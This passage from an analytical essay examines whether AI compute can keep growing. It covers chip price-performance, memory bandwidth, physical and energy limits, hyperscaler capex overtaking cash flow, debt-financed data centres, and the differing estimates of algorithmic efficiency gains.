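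But a package with twice as much silicon and memory also costs about twice as much to make, so its price-performance improves only through those savings. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and the newer chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar, a gain of 1.6× a year. Across many chips since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew only 1.32× a year, doubling about every two and a half years. The flagship comparison covers years when chips gained matrix units and began computing with 8-bit numbers, so it is a poor guide to a period without such changes.

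Stacking processors on top of one another would fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them, but the stack would be harder to cool. The H100 draws nearly 0.9 watts per square millimetre of its processor, and a second layer would double the heat that has to leave through the same surface. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, predicted that stacking and advanced packaging would raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. TSMC's plans to 2028 include nothing close to a tenfold increase for a single layer, and many stacked layers of processors would need far less power per operation to stay cool.

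Memory chips run cooler than logic chips, so manufacturers already stack them. In 2023, Asterisk published doubts that stacks could grow beyond 12 layers, but memory makers have since announced 16-layer stacks.

### The memory bottleneck

Processor performance has grown faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from memory. The survey on ALLPCB found that the computing performance of AI hardware doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, performance increases about 20-fold in ten years, but bandwidth only about fivefold.

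This matters most when a model generates text. Suppose a model's 70 billion weights take up 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total, and fit in the memory of one H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read every weight, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds, so a processor with ten times the peak arithmetic speed would barely help.

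Operators work around this by serving many users at once, so that reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. But the chip must also read a separate cache of earlier results for each user's conversation. Wing VC, an investment firm, calculates in its post *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that low-precision compute rose at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chip, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because lower-precision numbers also take fewer bytes to read.

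Slow memory limits training less because training processes data in very large batches, so the chip uses each weight in many calculations after reading it. Each additional chip also brings its own memory, so total bandwidth grows with the size of the cluster even if bandwidth per chip improves slowly. By mid-2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. A 2023 article in Asterisk, which missed the importance of reusing weights, had argued that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if memory transfers were to take no more than twice as long as before. However, memory is now a larger problem for training than it was in 2023, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, requires the model to generate a lot of text.

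Chip designers have responded by buying more and faster memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The 2025 share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if every cost estimate is off in the direction that moves the share most. These costs don't include networking, cooling or buildings.

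The processor accounts for only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so halving the cost of transistors would make the components only 6 or 7% cheaper. The stagnating cost of transistors therefore matters less for AI chips than it seems, while the price of memory matters much more. A designer could also double peak speed by adding a second processor without more memory. This would raise component cost by about 13%, but each processor would have half the memory bandwidth.

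Counting FLOP per second misses the benefit of better memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in its cache and each request adds about 1,000 tokens. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

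Nvidia's Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. In mid-2026 they made up half of peak compute but 73% of inference capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. One GB300 has eight times the modelled capacity of an H200.

This pace will probably not last. The same report puts the next gain, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin generation, at about 2.2×. The index also measures potential performance, and a GB300 running the Kimi K3 model reached only about half of the predicted throughput. Even so, these gains came in two years when transistors hardly improved, and they came in the kind of work that raw compute figures describe least accurately.

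### A ceiling from transistor size

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate when graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, would stop getting faster. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the small processors that work in parallel on one chip) explained almost all of the progress.

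They then projected both variables forward until each reached a limit. They assumed that transistors can't shrink below 0.7 nm and that the limit is probably below 3 nm. They also assumed that each core needs a minimum number of transistors, between 600,000, the lowest figure in the data, and 2.4 million, which is typical of the AI GPUs with the fewest transistors per core. When transistors can't shrink any more, designers can still divide them into more and smaller cores, until the cores can't shrink either. Across a thousand simulated projections, the median date was 2030 for the transistor limit and 2033 for the core limit. Performance would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second.

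That ceiling is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units, so it isn't directly comparable with the B200's 9×10^15, which is for 4-bit matrix arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the B200 reaches about 0.8×10^14 operations per second, which leaves room for a gain of 1.25× to 12.5×. If 4-bit matrix arithmetic kept its present advantage, its ceiling would be around 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second.

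The projected dates deserve little confidence. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the names of process nodes as a measure of transistor size because the names had once tracked the transistor's smallest dimension. But imec's A7 node, whose name corresponds to 0.7 nm, will still have transistors 42 nm apart, so a node name at the size limit won't mean that transistors have reached it. They also left out stacking and assumed that transistors would keep shrinking as fast as in the previous 15 years, but the shrinking has slowed. Chips may well keep improving after 2035, but more slowly than Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed they would before then.

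### A ceiling from energy

Ho and colleagues started from physics instead. They estimated the most operations per joule that a chip could perform using CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors. Their calculation has four steps.

1. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a few times 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature, a result known as Landauer's principle. Reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times as much or more, so they allowed 3×10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch.
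2. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation. With control circuits and other overhead, the number of switches per operation lies between 30 and 3,000.
3. Each switch also charges a wire. The energy for this is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. They allowed wires of 12.5 to 190 nm and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6, compared with about 0.7 volts today.
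4. They added the two costs, drawing each input at random from its range many times. Leakage turned out to be negligible.

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses about 5×10^−17 joules per operation and the wires use about the same, for a total of 10^−16 joules, or 10^16 operations per joule. The simulation gave a central estimate of 4.7×10^15, about half as many, because in most draws the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total.

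The H100 performs about 1.4×10^12 16-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplier is about 16 times as complex as a 4-bit one, so the limit has to be divided by 16 for comparison. The estimated remaining improvement is 207-fold, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the factor could easily be 40 or 1,000.

Dividing by 16 may make the limit look closer than it is, because real chips gain only about 4× from the same change. Measured directly in 4-bit operations, the B200 performs 9×10^12 per joule, and the central estimate is about 520 times higher.

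Energy costs also limit how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000 over five years, a tenth of the chip's price. If the chip were free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. To cut costs further, operators would need more efficient chips or cheaper power.

### Cotra's ceiling and the years left

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, a widely used forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, assumed much more room for improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her assumption as computation per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, then levelling off after a millionfold increase by 2100. Cotra considered this perhaps the least informed part of her model.

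She described a possible gain of 144× over the next 20 years or so: 3× from better transistors, 6× from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from lower costs. Costs would fall partly because progress slows. When a design stays current for longer, its makers can spread research costs over more units, buyers can use the chips for longer, and factories learn to produce them more cheaply. Chips could then keep getting cheaper for some years after they stopped getting better. A developer who has moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers has already used up 4× of the 6× gain from chips designed for deep learning.

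The energy limit casts doubt on the full six orders of magnitude. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip at the central estimate of that limit would perform about 1.7×10^23 4-bit operations per dollar of electricity, even if the chip were free. An H100 performs about 5×10^18 16-bit operations per dollar, counting chip and electricity. The difference is 4.5 orders of magnitude, or nearly 5 if counted from 2020. Reaching Cotra's ceiling would therefore require much cheaper electricity, a more favourable energy limit than the central estimate, or a different kind of hardware.

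| Limit | Counted from | Gain left | Recent rate | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | B200, 2024 | 1.25–12.5× | doubling in 2.3 years | 1–8 |
| Energy efficiency, Ho and colleagues, central estimate | H100, 2022 | 207× | 1.34× a year | 18 |
| The same, one standard deviation either way | H100, 2022 | 40–1,000× | 1.34× a year | 13–24 |
| Computation per dollar, Cotra | 2020 | 1,000,000× | doubling in 2.5 years | 50 |

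The rate of improvement in energy efficiency comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which measured whole systems. For chips, Epoch AI gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which don't quite match. At those rates, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit 16 or 21 years after the H100, respectively, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Whether the old rates of improvement continue matters far more than the physical limits. Without further gains from design, a 207-fold gain would take 44 to 56 years at the 10–13% a year that TSMC's planned processes offer. If chip progress disappoints in the next decade, the most likely reason is that it slowed long before reaching any physical limit.

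### Other ways to compute

Reversible computing could get past the energy limit of conventional chips. An ordinary circuit loses the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. A reversible circuit would recover most of that energy by raising and lowering voltages gradually and by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Because its circuits switch more slowly, a reversible chip needs more of them for the same throughput. Ho and colleagues note that designers would also have to rework their circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized. The start-up Vaire Computing has built test chips that recover some energy, but nobody sells a reversible processor for AI.

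Optical computing uses light in place of electric current. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but Asterisk explains that the channels that carry light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can hold far fewer of them. Optical processors for arithmetic exist as prototypes and small trial systems. Light is much closer to large-scale use for moving data between chips, and Nvidia has started to build optical connections into network switches.

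Analogue chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. The memory therefore does the multiplication and addition itself, which addresses the memory bottleneck because the weights don't have to move. A few companies have released small analogue chips that run modest models in cameras and other devices. Training is harder because it requires many tiny, accurate changes to the weights, and analogue components are noisy and drift over time. Converting the results back into digital numbers also uses up part of the energy saved.

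## Can spending and factory capacity keep compute growing?

Companies can probably keep compute growing fast for another two or three years, but increasingly with borrowed money. The largest buyers of AI chips now spend more on data centres than their businesses generate in cash, and chip and memory factories take years to expand. If budgets stopped rising, the amount of computing power companies buy each year would grow only as fast as chips' price-performance, or about 40% a year.

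### Most of the growth came from buying more

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Data centre capacity grew 3.1× a year and computing power grew 4.1×, so computing power per watt grew only 1.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra hardware accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in computing power.

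Other measures give a similar split:

| What grew | Growth per year | From more power or money | From better hardware | Share from more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× (power) | 1.3× | 79% |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× (power) | 1.4× | 70% |
| Leading supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2× (cost) | 1.25× | 76% |
| AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.7× (spending) | 1.5× | 57% |

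The second row comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in which the record power for a single site doubles every ten months and the record compute every seven months. The third uses Epoch AI's supercomputer data. The last combines 70% annual growth in large cloud companies' capital spending with the recent price-performance growth of 1.49× a year. Power and spending only approximate the number of chips, since newer chips each draw more power and cost more.

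Compute growth can therefore slow sharply while chips improve on schedule, or stay fast for some years after they stop improving.

### The slowdown since 2023

The 2.5× annual growth in AI chip sales applies only since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of the chips sold grew roughly 6× in 2023, when demand set off by ChatGPT coincided with the arrival of Nvidia's H100. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Google shipped chips equivalent to about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. The number of chips rose 3.1-fold, and the average chip became 1.9 times as powerful.

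In January 2026 Epoch AI had given a higher growth rate of 3.3× a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that this rate came from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, so it included the surge. Growth of 6× in one year and 2.5× in each of the next two averages 3.3× a year, so the lower figure doesn't show that growth slowed in 2026.

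Growth may have slowed a little further, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July, so any slowdown may just reflect a gap between chip generations. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew 4× a year while the world grew 3×, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow no faster than total production. To keep production growing 4× a year with chips that improve 1.3× a year, annual spending would have to triple every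 year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach nearly $30 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the world economy produces today.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Capital expenditure (capex) is what companies spend on buildings and equipment. For the large cloud companies, this is now mostly data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

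A company can pay for this out of operating cash flow, the cash its business generates. What remains after capex is free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to these four companies and Oracle, and found that capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter.

The five companies' capital spending overtook their cash flow when expected, for the first time since 2011. From January to September, they spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which relays a Reuters analysis.

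Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta sooner than the trend implied. On that trend, it would have happened in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. But *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports shortfalls of $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Some of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary, since it paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up stocks of chips to sell. Amazon's shortfall was $33.5 billion, while Microsoft had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

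A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a data centre up front but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. All five companies remain profitable. The rating agency S&P expects a slightly different group of six to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029.

But the gap would widen quickly if both trends continued from their 2026 level. The five companies would spend about $370 billion more than their operating cash flow in 2027 and over $1 trillion more in 2028. They have already cut share buybacks, the easiest source of extra cash, by 83% to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The rest has to come from savings, debt, leases or new shares. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*,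 citing the Financial Times.

Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in one day in October, the most since the company went public, though weak advertising revenue contributed. So far companies have not cut their spending plans in response. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has budgeted $278 billion for that year, up from $88 billion.

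### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme.

Most of that debt pays for chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can claim the hardware if the payments stop. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

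Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders paid for far more hardware than Anthropic could have bought itself, mostly before its revenue jumped to $47 billion by May 2026. Broadcom and its partners want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, disagrees and calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion.

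Both can be right, since a small cloud company without a guarantor pays much more to borrow. But the guarantees are a weak point. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as they had to cover other companies' debts. Google's parent also has less cash to spare than when it made the guarantees. Lenders will finance growth under this arrangement while revenue is soaring, but it has not yet been through a bad year.

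### Chips, memory and power

More spending increases compute only if suppliers can produce more of it. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors, limited AI chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the bottleneck changes almost every year. In Longport's account of his remarks, it moved from packaging to power and then to data centres, and is now returning to chip manufacturing.

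Tight supply helped raise the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged.

The supply of power and buildings has kept up better than many people feared. Companies have turned empty land into working data centres in under two years, even at the largest sites. Delays still happen. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

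### Each tenfold increase takes longer

In a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that compute growth will slow even if investors remain interested. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment would earn, so investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and look at the returns before they pay for the next. Larger steps take longer because they require more construction:

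| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | about zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | major upgrades to chip factories | 2 years |
| $300 billion | new chip factories | 4–5 years |

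Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises by four or five years.

Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035 and reduce average growth to about 1.55× a year. The delay exceeds one year per tenfold increase because each round of investment waits for the results of the one before, so the delays accumulate. These growth rates measure the dollar value of the compute, so with chips improving 1.4× a year, computing power would still grow about 2.2× a year despite the delays.

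The size of the effect is uncertain. The newsletter usually gives the increase per tenfold step as a year, but in one place it gives eight months and allows that it could be four months. Edelman and Ho also mention ways to save time. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days when one or two years was normal. Governments could push projects through, and robots might eventually speed up construction.

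Events since then are evidence against the idea that investors wait for results. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's lenders agreed to lend years before the chips could pay for themselves. The argument is stronger for chip factories. TSMC expected to need about three years to build one in Arizona, not counting permits, and software companies can't shorten that time much by paying more.

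### When budgets stop rising

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, starts from the cost of the largest training systems instead:

| Year | System | Peak FLOP per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7×10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1×10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, projected | | 1.5×10^22 | $140 billion |
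| 2030, on trend | | | $770 billion |

Computing power grows about 3.55× a year in this series and cost 2.35×. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop rising, only price-performance is left, and growth falls to 1.4× a year. From 2022 to 2028 the systems would have become 3.55^6, or about 2,000, times as powerful. The time needed to do this again is

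ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

which takes the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2050.

Commenters objected that assuming a flat budget for two decades was too pessimistic. One of them calculated growth from production instead. If factories make 1.3× as much chip area each year and each square millimetre becomes 1.2× as fast, compute grows 1.56× a year. Nesov reached almost the same figure by letting budgets grow 1.1× a year, since 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54. He used the dot-com boom as a guide to budget growth. After inflation, the biggest technology companies of 2025 could afford to invest three to four times as much a year as the largest projects of 2000 had cost. At about 1.55× a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and arrives around 2045. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s followed by a recovery, so growth would be much less smooth than these averages.

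Chip prices could also fall if sellers earned less on each chip. A commenter estimated that data centres would cost 30–60% less if most of Nvidia's profit margin disappeared. At 1.4× a year, that saving equals one to three years of progress, but buyers would get it only once. AI chips could also take up a larger share of existing factories' output. One commenter put their share of TSMC's most advanced production at only 5–10% in 2025, so it could grow before TSMC had to build more factories, but another expected shortages around 2028.

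Nesov's $140 billion ceiling on budgets already looks too low. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, although that money is spread across many sites and goes mostly to serving customers. But raising the ceiling more than fivefold, to $770 billion, would delay the start of the slowdown by only two years, from 2028 to 2030.

### A forecast that came too early

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The compute used for record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a growth rate of 11.5× a year. They argued that costs, chip shortages and the difficulty of splitting models across many chips would end this trend within a few years, and that the slowdown might already have begun.

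The trend did slow, as they predicted. If the earlier trend had continued from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest training run would have reached about 10^29 FLOP by mid-2025, 200 times as much as Grok 4 used. Training compute still grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2× a year. Readers who concluded in 2022 that developers would soon have to manage without much more compute were wrong, because companies were willing to spend far more than before.

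This is a reason to distrust any fixed ceiling on budgets, including Nesov's. But spending had more room to grow in 2022. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, so two more tenfold increases would take up nearly the whole economy. If spending kept growing 70% a year and the world economy 5%, AI capex would reach 10% of output in about five years.

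In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of compute, power and data to the end of the decade and judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the answer, commissioned the study, but the 2026 spending figures don't contradict it. Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter considers the present rate of compute growth unsustainable unless AI speeds up the economy dramatically, but it doesn't predict an abrupt halt in 2029, so it is also compatible with the study.

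### Chip sales pay for chip research

Nesov assumes chips keep improving 1.4× a year after spending on them stops growing. One commenter doubted this because chipmakers pay for research out of sales. If sales level off, research budgets probably will too, and the commenter thought hardware efficiency gains might then drop to near zero.

That goes too far, since a flat research budget still pays for research, though the gains get smaller over time. In the data of Bloom, Jones and colleagues, chip research had to grow nearly 7% a year to keep transistor counts growing 35%. If the same relation holds for price-performance and research effort stays flat, the rate of improvement after t years is

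g(t) = g₀ / (1 + 0.22 × g₀ × t)

Here g₀ is the initial rate, ln 1.4, and 0.22 is the logarithmic growth rate of research divided by the logarithmic growth rate of transistor counts. Annual improvement would fall from 1.4× to about 1.2× after ten years and 1.14× after twenty. The second 2,000-fold increase would take about 60 years instead of 22.6.

The true figure is probably lower, because sales of phones and other electronics also pay for better transistors, and chipmakers could spend more of their revenue on research. New manufacturing methods take many years to reach the market, so research funded by today's boom may still improve chips well into the 2030s. But the calculation shows that spending and chip improvement, which forecasters often treat as separate, could slow together.

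### Cheaper AI can raise spending on compute

Better algorithms let a company deliver the same service with less computation, but they may not reduce the need for chips, because a cheaper service attracts more use. When use grows enough to raise total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Digitimes reports the same argument about AI, where the cost of using models falls roughly tenfold a year.

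Which effect wins depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose algorithms become A times as efficient and sellers pass on the whole saving. The price falls by a factor of A, and usage rises by a factor of A^ε. Each unit of use needs only 1/A as much computation, so

change in compute used = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

Demand for compute therefore rises if the elasticity ε is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. If efficiency doubles, an elasticity of 1.5 means 2.8 times the usage and 1.4 times the compute, while an elasticity of 0.5 means 1.4 times the usage and 29% less compute. When chips get cheaper instead, companies always buy more computing power, but they spend more on it only if ε exceeds 1.

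Recent growth suggests that the elasticity of demand is high but doesn't prove it. 王 reports that Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives companies access to AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while spending by its large corporate customers rose almost sevenfold. If those customers were typical, the price per token fell by more than half. The elasticity would be about 3 if lower prices caused all the growth in use, but the models also improved and companies found new uses for them, so demand would have grown even at constant prices.

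The elasticity of demand will probably fall as AI takes up more of its customers' budgets, because nobody can keep spending a larger share of their income on one thing. For now, better algorithms probably encourage companies to buy more chips. If so, they would help postpone a stall caused by a lack of money, by raising the revenue that pays for new data centres. If factories or electricity are scarce, higher demand mainly raises the price of compute until producers can expand, though better algorithms would still get more work out of every existing chip.

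## How fast are algorithms improving, and what do the estimates measure?

By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year. But the central figures range from 1.6× to 60× a year, largely because researchers measure different things under the same name. Many estimates measure how much less compute latecomers need to match an existing model. To judge the effect of a stall in compute, we need to know how much the best models would still improve if their developers had no more compute than before. The most direct estimate is that they would improve a little over half as much as they have recently, with a wide margin of error.

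### Following the cheapest model to reach a score

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score on some test and track the least training compute with which any model has reached it. Suppose four models all score 60%:

| Model | Release | Training compute | New low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 8×10^23 FLOP | yes |
| B | July 2023 | 10×10^23 FLOP | no |
| C | January 2024 | 2×10^23 FLOP | yes |
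| D | January 2025 | 0.5×10^23 FLOP | yes |

Model B is excluded because it used more compute than A. The compute required fell fourfold from A to C and fourfold again from C to D, so a straight line fitted to the logarithms of compute gives an efficiency gain of 4× a year.

This result depends heavily on model A. The first developer to reach a level often uses a lot of compute to get there. If A had used ten times as much compute, B would also have counted as a new low, and the best-fitting line would give about 11.8× a year, even with B, C and D unchanged.

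The same thing happens with real data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the method on ten overlapping ranges of capability and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

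The highest headline figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis scores models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of widely used benchmarks. The median across capability levels is 16× a year, and an average using the author's own weights for each level is about 60×. One level gave an implausible 30,000×. The author expected 20× overall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

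### Separating compute from everything else

The alternative is to fit a statistical model of how capability depends on training compute and release date across many AI systems. Any improvement that compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress. This method uses more data, but its estimate depends on how the researchers assume compute affects capability.

The familiar estimate that algorithms improve 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. A later calculation with updated data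 gave a wider range of 1.5× to 64×.

The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come from post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tackles another problem, which is that most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Its authors put models and tests on a common scale, using the formula

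score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks gives each model a single value of C, such as 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

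Ho, Denain and colleagues then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating efficiency takes three steps.

1. They find k from families of models that share a training recipe, so that mainly compute differs within each family. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families give an average of 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability.
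2. Using this k, they calculate b for the models that were the most capable at their release. It rises by 0.297 units a year.
3. They work out how much extra compute would have given the same gain. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

The weak point is k, the slope relating capability to compute, which is estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 has a slope of 0.20, which implies an efficiency gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which implies 20×. With a lower slope, extra compute adds less capability, so more is needed to match the same improvement in algorithms. Across the three model families, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

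The same paper contains several alternative calculations. Comparing them shows where most of the uncertainty comes from:

| How the authors estimated it | Capability gained per year at fixed compute | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the Llama families | 0.30 (0.1–0.5) | 6× (1–50×) |
| Slope from all models | 0.21 (0.02–0.41) | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) |
| Regression on compute and date together | 0.37 (0.29–0.46) | 20× (7–40×) |
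| Direct comparison of models, median | 0.4 (0.1–1.6) | 10× (2–400×) |

The central estimates differ by a factor of two in the middle column and by a factor of seven in the last. Researchers therefore agree more closely on how much capability the new methods add than on how much extra compute would produce the same gain. The middle column is also more useful for understanding what happens when compute runs short.

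All four calculations have flaws. A slope fitted to all models overstates the effect of compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Similarly, the regression can't reliably separate the effects of compute and date, because the two rise together.

### Shared progress and private methods

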